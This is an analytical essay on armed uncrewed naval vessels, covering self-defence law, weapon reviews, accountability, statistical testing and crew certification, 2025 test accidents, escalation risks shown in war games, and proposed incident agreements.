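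Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence after an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice treats an armed attack as more serious than an ordinary use of force, while the United States recognises no gap between the two. Fiveson argues that an isolated attack on an uncrewed craft could never be serious enough, because it could not kill anyone. Stamper thinks it sometimes could be. The court has not ruled out that mining a single warship could qualify, and Stamper sees no reason why destroying an expensive uncrewed one should always fall short.

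Governments seem to respond less forcefully when no one is aboard. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth $176 million in June 2019. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if a pilot had been in danger. In an American war game that Stamper cites, every team approved strikes after losing a crewed aircraft, and none did after losing only a drone. This restraint could reflect prudence more than law. States can also ask for compensation. The Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* mentions this option in discussing a case where an American F-16 destroyed a Turkish drone.

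### May a crew kill to save an empty boat?

Force used to stop an ongoing attack on a USV is easier to justify than a strike days later. Stamper would allow direct defensive force against an immediate threat, with warnings first if there is time, but would not let a state strike early to protect uncrewed property alone. A later response would need evidence of a continuing danger, because punishment is not self-defence. Its scale would depend on what was needed to end that danger, not on the price of the boat.

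None of this gives a boat the same value as a life. Some rules of engagement allow deadly force to protect property only if it is essential to the mission or contains secret equipment. Under such rules, sailors could fire on a crew to stop them seizing a vessel that was screening a convoy from missiles, but not to stop them taking a cheap weather drone. A vessel's capture may do more damage than its destruction, so wiping its data remotely might remove the need to kill anyone. If two states are at war, enemy sailors are lawful targets whether or not they threaten the boat, but fishermen who try to tow it away are not necessarily enemy fighters.

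Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, has suggested that machines might be allowed to fire on their own only in immediate self-defence. This exception makes sense for a crewed ship facing a supersonic missile, but it works badly if urgency is the only condition. The captain of USS Vincennes believed he was defending his ship when he shot down an airliner, and the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 believed their battery was under attack. Under this exception, a machine with the same false information would have been allowed to fire in both cases.

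The "self" in self-defense is also ambiguous. If it includes an uncrewed vessel, the exception would let software kill people to save equipment, and an enemy could trigger it by sending civilians close to the vessel. A safer exception would cover only incoming munitions that threaten people and that sensors can reliably distinguish from aircraft and boats. An uncrewed vessel could also shoot down a missile aimed at itself, provided that doing so endangered nobody. Firing on anything that might have people aboard would require a person's approval, even if the delay meant losing the vessel.

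### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state develops or buys a weapon as well as when it brings one into service. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons also requires a legal review. Article 36 sets up no outside body to check a state's review, and states need not publish the result.

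Lawyers need to review an armed USV as a whole system, because its software could target the wrong people even if the hull is an ordinary boat and the machine gun has been lawful for decades. The review should consider the waters where the navy plans to use the USV, since a weapon may be lawful in the empty ocean and indiscriminate in a fishing ground. It should also cover what the USV does when an enemy crew surrenders, when its communications link fails and when its sensors give conflicting readings. The navy would have to give the captain the answers as conditions of use, because a captain told only that the weapon is "lawful in some circumstances" wouldn't know which ones.

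### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

Suppose an armed USV kills a fishing crew because its software mistook a pole for a rocket launcher and an officer approved the shot. An honest, reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime, provided the people involved took feasible precautions. If the officer never looked at the camera image, the attack may well have been unlawful, but a criminal conviction would normally require more than carelessness.

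Commanders can be guilty of crimes they order, and of those they knew about or should have foreseen and failed to prevent. A captain who had seen the same mistake in tests and left the rule unchanged would be at serious legal risk. To assign legal responsibility, Devitt looks for a real connection between person and machine, in which the person directs the machine's activities and is accountable for its behaviour. That connection is hard to show if the captain's consent was only nominal.

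A developer who hid the test results may deserve more blame than anyone aboard, but criminal law is hard to apply to developers. They may have written the software years earlier, without knowing where a navy would use it, and dozens of people may have worked on the faulty part. Contract penalties or a prosecution for fraud may be more realistic than a war crimes trial. The case against an engineer who knowingly designed a system to attack civilians would be much simpler.

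The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under the general rule in Pedrozo's article for SPIL Mumbai, an international law society, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. The acts of its armed forces, including their use of software, are attributable to it, so the victims' government doesn't have to prove which person was at fault. It must still show a breach, which is difficult without the vessel's sensor data and the record of who approved the shot, and the attacking navy usually holds both.

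## How would a navy know that a team is ready to fight?

A legal review can set conditions for using an armed vessel, but someone has to show that the vessel and its operators can meet them. Certification may not be enough to show this. Before USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in 2024, the Navy had trained and certified the strike group's watch teams to challenge a superior who is making a mistake. According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that those sailors had enough information and time to prevent the accident but failed to speak up.

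### What the team has to show

Before a team may use lethal force, it needs evidence on five points.

| What to show | How to test it | Result that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel navigates safely | Crossing traffic, fog, shallow water and a stopped boat in its path | A collision, or a near miss that the operator did not notice |
| It identifies targets reliably | A few mock attackers among real ferries and fishing boats | A harmless contact meets the criteria for firing |
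| It obeys stop commands | Stop orders at every stage of an attack, including the last seconds | A shot after the order should have taken effect |
| It degrades safely, so that a fault makes it less capable but no more dangerous | A cut link, a blinded camera, jammed satellite navigation | It keeps a permission to fire that it should have lost |
| Its operators understand it | Operators predict what it will do before each trial | Confident predictions that turn out wrong |

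Stop commands are the cheapest to test. A computer on the pier can send one every 10 seconds, or 3,000 in about eight hours. Identification is the most expensive to test because almost any classifier looks good on an empty test range, so the testers need other vessels to provide clutter.

### Why clean trials prove so little

If a system fails in a share p of trials, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, as long as the trials are independent. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is

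p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

Suppose that each trial shows the vessel one harmless contact, and that it wrongly treats 1% of them as targets. In the strait from the earlier example, with 48 harmless contacts, it would have a 38% chance of treating at least one as a target. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 minutes each, these would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year of continuous testing. If the vessel fails once, the testers need about 470 trials in total, instead of 300, to show a rate below 1%.

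Test runs are also hard to make independent. If a team does 300 runs on two calm afternoons against the same three boats, the results apply mainly to those boats in that weather, and a camera that fails in fog could pass every run.

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on conditions that are likely to cause trouble, though they have to think of those conditions in advance. Suppose that fog among fishing boats accounts for 1% of real encounters. About three of 300 randomly chosen trials would include it. If the testers instead run all 300 trials in those conditions and see no failures, they can bound the failure rate there at 1%, and the contribution of those conditions to the overall failure rate at 0.01%.

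A navy can test the software and the officer separately and multiply their error rates only if the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. For example, 300 trials without an error for the software and 30 for the officer put upper limits of 1% and about 10% on their error rates. Multiplying these limits would suggest that both fail together at most once in 1,000 encounters. But people who are unsure often defer to a machine, so the officer has to take the test with the machine's wrong label on the screen.

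### When the software or the enemy changes

A team that runs 10 trials a day on software that changes every month can complete at most about 300 trials of one version. The limit reaches 1% just as an update makes the evidence out of date. Updates are often necessary. After the Gettysburg accident, a senior officer praised the Navy's suppliers for quickly correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, according to TWZ. But each correction also changes the system that earlier trials tested.

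Engineers can recover part of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the old and new versions and examining each contact whose label has changed. A computer can replay thousands of contacts overnight. The replay can't show how a fishing boat would have responded if the new version had warned it sooner, so some trials at sea are still necessary.

An adaptive enemy is a more serious problem, because the 3/n rule assumes that future encounters will resemble the trials. An enemy who finds a weakness that appears in only one of 1,000 ordinary encounters can reproduce it every time. A navy therefore needs testers who are free to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses. A failure rate cannot replace the list of things to fix that these testers produce.

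The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing but sets no numerical limit on failures. The officials who approve a weapon have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they should at least record the figure.

### The accidents of 2025

Two American test accidents in 2025 involved basic boat handling, with no weapons in use. In July, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. One boat came from Saronic, maker of the Corsair, and the other from BlackSea Technologies, maker of the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching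 at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision.

Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it. The captain went into the water and was rescued.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. A boat and its software may each work well alone but fail together, which is a good reason to test the whole combination.

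The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product. Reuters also reported that the Navy office that buys the boats was under review after a series of setbacks.

Most of the changes that followed were organisational. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center* lists a series of offices that have handled uncrewed systems, one of them short-lived. In August 2026 the Navy put a single manager in charge of buying uncrewed systems and setting their technical standards, and in September it opened the development centre in Virginia. There is no public record of a new safety procedure, such as a physical lock on the engine of any boat under tow or an automatic halt for all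 boats when one stops. Corsairs struck Bandar Abbas about a year after the collision. The Navy may well have fixed the faults by then, but it has not published test results showing this.

The new centre's plans address several points in the table. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the centre will test systems at sea, against simulated threats and with degraded communications, then develop those that succeed and retire those that fail. Admiral Caudle wrote, "A prototype is not combat power," and listed a trained sailor, a reliable system and clear authorities among the things a prototype lacks.

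But Caudle also expects the centre to speed up delivery to the fleet, according to Naval Today's *US Navy sets up new center to accelerate unmanned systems integration* (2026). This expectation will make it hard for the centre to fail a popular system, so outside checks matter more. That is an argument against the Pentagon's proposed cut to the office that provides them.

### What exercises have demonstrated

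Exercises have produced better evidence about navigation than about identification. During Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, part of a US Pacific Fleet series of exercises with uncrewed systems, four large USVs travelled a combined 46,651 nautical miles, mainly under autonomous control (Seapower's *Midshipmen Visit Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One*). If none of them had a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one collision per 15,500 nautical miles. That bound is useful for planning an ocean passage but less reassuring for a strait. A count of how often sailors had to take over would make it more informative.

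FLEX 2026, which the US Fourth Fleet held off Key West from 24 to 30 April, was closer to combat. Commercial drones and USVs worked with helicopters and the littoral combat ship USS Wichita to find, track and target a captured drug boat. The exercise ended with a law-enforcement interception and the destruction of several captured boats, according to *U.S. Naval Forces Southern Command/U.S. 4th Fleet Completes FLEX in Key West* (Archer, 2026). The fleet went from a concept in December to working systems in April.

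The test proved that the equipment could pass a target from one platform to another and destroy it. Archer, a naval officer, writes that it proved the concept's effectiveness in the real world, but the organisers supplied the targets. Real smuggling boats have people aboard and may travel among fishing boats that look much the same. The test was also small. If the team destroyed five boats in five attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

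Civilians operated some of the vessels. Photo captions from the US military's media service describe government workers controlling Tsunami USVs (DVIDS's *FLEX 2026 in Key West, Florida* (2026)) and contractors controlling another vessel (DVIDS's *FLEX 2026* (2026)). It makes sense for experts to test new equipment, but their success doesn't show that a sailor could do the same at 3 a.m. after a month at sea.

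The Navy has also attacked retired warships, which are good targets for checking weapons but, being empty, poor ones for checking judgement. In September 2025 the littoral combat ship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and a USV at the former frigate Simpson, and the drones made three strikes (Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026)). The GARC had its first live-fire training in July 2026, during an exercise off Hawaii that sank the former amphibious assault ship Peleliu (Barrett's *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026)). The sinking took place five days after Corsairs went into combat, but the Corsair is a different boat, so the timing doesn't mean that it fought untested.

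Portugal hosts REPMUS, an annual exercise where NATO navies and companies try out experimental uncrewed systems together. Such trials can reveal that one navy can't control another's boat, which would matter in combat if the ship controlling the boat sank and an ally had to take over. They are less suitable for certifying a crew, because both the prototypes and the people may have changed by the time a vessel deploys.

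### Who will operate the boats?

Captain Garrett Miller told a conference in January 2026 that the Navy's force of small USVs had grown from four to hundreds during 2025 (Fletcher). Later that month the Navy established USV Divisions 31, 32 and 33 in California, all under one squadron (Alfaro). An earlier division, Division 11, dates from January 2025, according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony* (2026).

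The lieutenants who command the divisions also have to develop the tactics and procedures for using the vessels (DVIDS's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (2026)). This is reasonable while few others have the experience, but somebody outside the division should set the pass mark. The new centre could set it, since ExecutiveGov reports that the centre will build a framework of tactical instruction to certify new platforms.

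CNA warned in 2021 that the Navy was neglecting the human half of the team. For example, the head of the Navy had ordered one staff office to provide a new force that combined crewed and uncrewed units, but had not ordered the personnel office to provide the people. CNA also doubted that uncrewed systems would save much labour, because the Air Force's drones had created more work in maintenance and intelligence. It expected sailors to need almost constant training as the technology changed.

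In 2024 the Navy created an enlisted specialism for these people, the robotics warfare specialist (U.S. Fleet Forces Command). These sailors both repair and operate the vessels, according to Surface Warfare Magazine's *SNA 2026 Issue* (2026), so an operator may recognise a fault that someone who only pilots them would miss. Carnegie Mellon University tested a curriculum for them in the summer of 2024. Its designers had argued about whether to include programming and AI, since the specialists don't write code or train models, but the participants found both subjects valuable.

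A new career path for officers alternates between crewed warships and USV units. In March 2026 the first two ensigns completed a 12-month tour with a USV squadron and earned a specialist qualification (Davidson, 2026, *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*). They then left for the basic course for junior officers and their first warship. Because they learned to work with uncrewed vessels before qualifying aboard a crewed one, they may be open to new methods, but they have little experience of judging contacts. Naval Academy students used uncrewed systems from patrol craft for the first time in the summer of 2026 (War Department, *Naval Academy Integrates Robotics, Autonomous Systems Into Summer Training*).

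These steps address much of CNA's complaint about careers, but they don't yet show that the new operators can decide when to fire. The subjects Surface Warfare Magazine lists for robotics specialists are technical, such as radio theory and fluid dynamics. A little AI training may even make operators trust an AI's advice too much, as the nine-country experiment suggested.

The sailors who direct fighter pilots by radio progress through seven levels, each with its own requirements for knowledge and quality of work. USV operators could also qualify in stages, first to steer one vessel, then several, and only later to supervise a weapon.

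### Training since Gettysburg

The Navy responded to the Gettysburg accident with 15 training initiatives, led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. TWZ's account of the briefing doesn't describe them, so it isn't clear whether any makes crews practise with faulty identification equipment. At least one should, because Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of failed equipment as well as rushed training.

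The centre expected to graduate about 145 tactics instructors in 2026, up from 84 in 2015, according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet. Its advanced tactical training for warships lasts a week in port and up to 16 days at sea (Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet), which is enough time for a demanding test.

### A certification drill

The drill below uses the frigate and armed USV from the earlier example of a convoy in a strait. It lasts one four-hour watch, and the crew runs it first in a simulator and then at sea with the firing circuits cut. Evaluators add false contacts to the real traffic. For the first two hours the classifier is almost always right, so the crew has time to start trusting it.

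| Time into the watch | What the evaluators do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Hide half of all friendly IFF replies and tell only the outgoing watch about the fault | The incoming watch learns of it at the handover and tells the other ships |
| 2:10 | Make the classifier label a fishing boat as an armed attacker | The officer checks the camera, rejects the label and gives a reason |
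| 2:35 | Send a friendly helicopter back early, with no IFF reply | The crew checks the flight schedule and calls the pilot. Nobody treats silence as proof of hostility |
| 2:50 | Send a real attack, with good data | The crew recognises it and fires in time |
| 3:10 | Have a junior sailor call "hold fire" during an approved engagement | The console operator stops the gun before asking why |
| 3:30 | Jam the USV's link as an attack boat approaches among fishing boats | The gun locks within five seconds. The frigate covers the gap with its own guns, and the officer approves targets afresh when the link returns |

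Evaluators should change the order and timing for every watch and sometimes combine the faults, as happened aboard Gettysburg. The real attacks are essential because a crew could otherwise pass by never firing.

A team should fail if it fires even one simulated shot at a friendly or civilian contact, or if the USV fires after its gun should have locked. To pass, the crew might also have to stop nine out of 10 attacks. Letting one attack in 10 through is defensible only while the ship has other layers of defence, and the evaluators should check that it does.

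One watch without a mistake is weak evidence that a crew is ready. A crew with a 5% chance of firing wrongly each time the evaluators set a trap would get through six traps without a mistake 74% of the time, but through 30 only 21% of the time. Passing all 30, spread over five or more watches, would put an upper limit of just under 10% on the crew's estimated error rate. Even a very good crew, with an error rate of 1%, would fail this longer test about a quarter of the time, so failing it once shouldn't end anyone's career. The evaluators should still count every attempt, because otherwise a poor crew could repeat the test until it passed by luck.

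Sailors who know they are being tested also look harder for tricks. Airports deal with this problem by occasionally inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. A warship could insert a false contact during a routine watch, but only with its weapons disabled and in waters where a real attack is unlikely.

The certificate should list the software version, the officers and the ships that took part, and it should lapse when any of these changes substantially. Under this rule, Gettysburg's watch team, which had spent little time with its strike group, would have had to repeat part of the drill with the carrier's aircraft before it took charge of air defence again. A fleet commander could use the drill results to set the team's Delegated Autonomy Level.

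## Could a clash between uncrewed vessels escalate?

Even a well-drilled team can lose a vessel or sink another country's, and the two governments then have to decide how to respond. Escalation means that a conflict becomes more intense, spreads to new areas, or both. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unplanned incident, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned move has unexpected consequences. Either could happen with uncrewed vessels. A software fault might make one ram a patrol boat, or a navy might sink an uncrewed boat as a warning and its owner might take this as the start of a war.

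### Two views of a cheap loss

Losing a machine instead of a crew may give leaders more room for restraint. Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that leaders who lose a drone see less need to weaken the attacker's forces and feel less anger than leaders who lose a crew. They can also keep quiet about the loss more easily, because there is no prisoner or funeral. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In a later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" (Seed Daily), so a government can hurt a rival without killing anyone.

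UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make force seem less risky and so lower the political threshold for using it. The other side may also feel freer to attack them. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and found in a separate war game that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a drone.

Both views can be right, because the overall risk depends on the number of incidents as well as the danger of each one. Suppose losing a crewed ship to an attack leads to serious retaliation half the time, and losing an uncrewed one does so one time in 20. Uncrewed vessels then reduce the risk only if navies lose fewer than ten of them for each crewed ship they would otherwise have lost. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones.

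Machines may also communicate intentions badly. A captain who wants to calm an encounter can slow down, turn away and talk to the other captain by radio. Software may slow down and turn away but fail to recognise when the other side does the same. Automation can convey a threat very forcefully, though. In 2019 Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to get through, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), an article in Vox. The threat might have been more believable because the system needed no further order to fire. But Soviet leaders could not have inspected the program, and Kennedy would have had to trust it not to mistake an ambiguous movement for an attempt to break the blockade.

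The last worry is that automated forces could escalate a clash before governments can respond. In 2010 trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre uses this "flash crash" to explain how automated forces might start a "flash war". If each side's software takes 10 seconds to detect a shot and reply, together they can fire 60 shots in 10 minutes, probably before either foreign minister has heard about the first.

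A fight between two small boats would normally end sooner than that, because one sinks or both run out of ammunition. The fight becomes much more dangerous if the boats' reports automatically trigger weapons on other ships. A fleet can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any fire from a second vessel, except against incoming missiles. The shot limit in the earlier order for an armed boat has the same effect on a smaller scale.

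### What war games have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is based on a war game set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The game's designer, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anybody caring, but the fighting escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that".

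In a RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also found that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, which is risky because the enemy can't see the setting and may learn of it only when the system fires. RAND called its work exploratory, and one game can show that a chain of events is possible but not how likely it is.

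Lin-Greenberg designed a more controlled test, in which 28 players with military experience formed seven teams, each representing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

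Only the three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. Players on the other four joked about the drone, and one team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. The four teams still wanted to discourage further attacks and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, a higher alert level and a show of force.

Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have struck regardless of what they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. But the games give only a rough estimate of the size of the difference. With no strikes in four games, the true rate after a drone loss could still be as high as 53%, using the same 95% confidence calculation as for clean test runs. In a survey, 158 American officers also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed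 aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

The scenario limits the findings more than the number of teams does. Nobody played Katunia, so the games measured only the first response, whereas escalation depends on how each side reacts to the other. One of the restrained teams planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots in danger if Katunia fired again. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if attacks continue, especially for a state with few drones to lose. All the players were responding to the loss of an aircraft, not to an enemy towing away an intact vessel.

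A newer wargame was closer to a naval skirmish. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the US president. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia boats were near a US carrier group close to the Taiwan Strait, and the Navy had a new AI weapon. The teams first recommended rules of engagement. In the script, the president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

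The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither accuracy nor training made a detectable difference to the human teams' choices. This is troubling because both should affect how much freedom a weapon gets. After the fatal misfire, 94% of the teams that had been aggressive in the first round chose aggressive actions again, as did 65% of those that had first tried to calm the crisis. Their own side had caused the deaths, so restraint took more than controlling anger over a loss. The teams' choices also depended on whether China then sought to escalate.

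Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI language models play the same game. Describing every simulated player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the models' choices. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones. But a navy could use the same test before letting a model advise commanders in a crisis.

The Vox article describes a similar game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, from the point of view of a player on the Chinese side. In the game, China had a new system that could coordinate the defences of all its ships and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group kept a person in the loop however tense the crisis became, but the script still had the system malfunction and kill Americans. Since the designers wrote these misfires in advance, the games show how people respond to a misfire but not how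 often real systems would misfire.

A war game played once or twice is useful mainly for showing how and why people reach their decisions, according to War on the Rocks. The joking about the Predator is useful because it shows what the players thought they had lost. A navy shouldn't use the result to predict that an enemy will treat the loss of its boats as unimportant.

### Vessels that navies have seized or fought over

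Seizures of uncrewed craft have mostly ended quietly. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider, a slow research craft, from the South China Sea off the Philippines while its mother ship was nearby. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later.

In August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard support ship, the Shahid Baziar, began towing a US Saildrone Explorer in the Persian Gulf at about 11 p.m. The US sent the patrol ship Thunderbolt and a helicopter from Bahrain. The Iranians released the tow line and left about four hours later, according to Marine Technology News' *Iran Caught Trying to Capture US Navy Sea Drone*. Iran did not acknowledge the incident (The Hill's *Navy says Iranian ship tried to capture unmanned drone in Gulf*). Days later, an Iranian warship took two more Saildrones from the Red Sea and released them the next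 day, after American destroyers intervened.

These cases support the hopeful view, since nobody fired. But the August incident shows how an uncrewed vessel can put people at risk. The Navy said the Saildrone used commercially available technology and held no classified information, yet its seizure led to an hours-long nighttime confrontation between American and Iranian crews. If a nervous sailor on either side had opened fire, the Saildrone's low cost would not have limited the response.

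The attempt to seize a Saildrone in September 2026 ended very differently, with two Iranian boats destroyed. The vessel was uncrewed and of the same make in both years, but by 2026 the two countries were at war, which probably explains the difference better than anything about the vessel. Lin-Greenberg's theory is mainly about how a state responds to losing a drone, not how much force it will use to keep one.

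A newer case is still unclear. In a statement published by Iran's Young Journalists Club, the Revolutionary Guard's navy said it had captured a Corsair that the United States was using to rescue the pilot of the F-16 that went down on 4 December. It claimed to have cut the boat's satellite and radio links and guided it to the Iranian coast. Washington had not confirmed the claim when Báo Mới's *Iran tuyên bố bắt sống xuồng không người lái hiện đại* reported it. Iranian media showed a boat resembling a Corsair on a beach, and Il Giornale's *Il drone americano finisce nelle mani dei pasdaran* says the boat ran aground near the port of Sirik. The pictures don't prove the Iranian account, because a stranded boat could have been hijacked or jammed, or could have broken down.

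If the account is true, the United States has to decide whether to destroy the boat, demand it back or write it off. Iran values it at more than $1.5 million, but its software and radios could be worth much more to an enemy. A strike on the beach could kill the people examining the boat. The loss of secret equipment is therefore a reason to escalate even if no one has been hurt. The Predator teams considered this reason but mostly dismissed it.

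Close encounters outside the war have passed without violence. In June 2026 a Lightfish, a small vessel built by the Californian company Seasats, filmed a Chinese destroyer about 105 km off the Philippine island of Luzon. *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions no Chinese reaction to the approach. The vessel was private, but Seasats has more than $100 million in American government contracts. A destroyer's crew could not easily tell whether such a vessel was filming for a company, spying for a navy or carrying explosives.

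The largest Chinese equivalent is a research ship built to control more than 50 uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. In May 2026, the Philippines accused it and three other vessels of illegal research and threatened to send aircraft and boats to drive them away (Lopez, 2026, *Philippines Accuses China of Conducting Illegal Marine Research*). A coast guard that wants to stop a swarm of survey drones may find it easier to confront the mother ship, which has people aboard.

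Fights between uncrewed craft have provided little evidence about escalation. When a Ukrainian boat sank a Russian one in September 2026, the two countries had been in open war for more than four years, so there was no peace for either government to preserve.

### What existing rules ask of an uncrewed vessel

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres around each other's ships. It requires their ships to keep well clear of one another, follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and use recognised signals to announce their manoeuvres. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. The two navies exchange information about incidents and meet regularly to review them.

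Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. It gives ships that meet unexpectedly radio frequencies and short coded phrases to use, and advises commanders not to aim weapons or fire-control radars at each other. The United States and China refer to it in their own agreements on air and sea safety.

Neither set of rules was written for uncrewed surface vessels. Some existing agreements cover only crewed craft, and others call for precautions such as a constant human lookout, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). In practice, an uncrewed vessel could still follow many of the rules.

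| Rule or signal | What an uncrewed vessel could do |
|---|---|
| Keep clear and avoid collisions | Software can do this in ordinary traffic, but may struggle with a ship that deliberately blocks it |
| Keep a lookout | Cameras, radar and microphones can watch constantly, though lawyers may not accept them as a lookout |
| Announce a turn by horn or light | Giving the signal is easy. Recognising one from another ship requires suitable sensors and software |
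| Use coded phrases by radio | It can transmit them and respond to a fixed list |
| Answer an unexpected question | It needs a working link to an operator |
| Do not aim weapons | It can keep a gun pointing away and locked. An explosive boat aims its weapon by steering |
| Do not light up a ship's bridge or use fire-control radar on it | Engineers can block both outside combat |

The rule against aiming weapons is the hardest to adapt. A gunboat can pass close to a frigate with its gun turned away, but an explosive boat pointing its bow at the frigate looks the same whether it is attacking or about to cross behind it. Such boats would need to stay much farther away than crewed patrol craft do.

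The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near misses but did not end them. Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ships in the 1980s, and Chinese warships have made dangerously close approaches despite their government's safety agreements. Such rules don't stop a government that wants a confrontation, but they may still limit the confrontation. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but CNAS suggests that firearms might have killed more.

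### A proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 CNAS paper *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement to do for autonomous craft what the 1972 agreement had done for crewed ships. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the idea was new enough that one person thought, after a later workshop, that people had spent more hours on it that day than in all the time before. The charity had given CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible.

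The 2024 CNAS study, by retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, developed the idea for the United States and China. Its most useful contribution is a list of what each side could check. Another navy can see where a vessel goes, how it behaves, what markings and lights it carries and, sometimes, whether it is armed. It can also compare the position the vessel broadcasts with its own radar track. It can't readily tell whether an operator or software is in control, what the software will do if someone attacks the vessel, or which state owns it.

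A light or painted symbol could show a warship's crew that a vessel has nobody aboard, so that they don't treat an unanswered radio call as a threat. A marking that showed the vessel's level of autonomy would be much less reliable, because outsiders could not check whether it had changed when a vessel such as the Corsair switched between remote and autonomous control. Markings might also encourage attacks by showing an enemy that nobody would die. A navy that trusted them completely could kill a fishing crew that had taken over a marked boat or was trying to tow it.

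Keep-out distances are easy to check because both sides can measure them by radar, but it is hard to choose the right distance. A 35-knot boat covers 5.4 km in five minutes, so a crew that wanted five minutes' warning would need a keep-out distance of at least 5.4 km. The shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz are only about 3.7 km wide in each direction. A shorter distance with a speed limit would fit, but a slow-moving boat 1.5 km away could still accelerate and arrive in under 90 seconds. The 1972 agreement requires ships to keep clear but sets no fixed distance, so captains have to judge it themselves. Software has to be given a specific distance, which will probably have to be different in a strait and on the open ocean.

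CNAS also suggests areas where neither side would send armed uncrewed vessels. If both sides could agree on the boundaries, these areas would be simpler to monitor than a distance kept around every moving ship. In the South China Sea, the two sides disagree about whose waters these are, so agreeing to even a safety zone could look like a concession.

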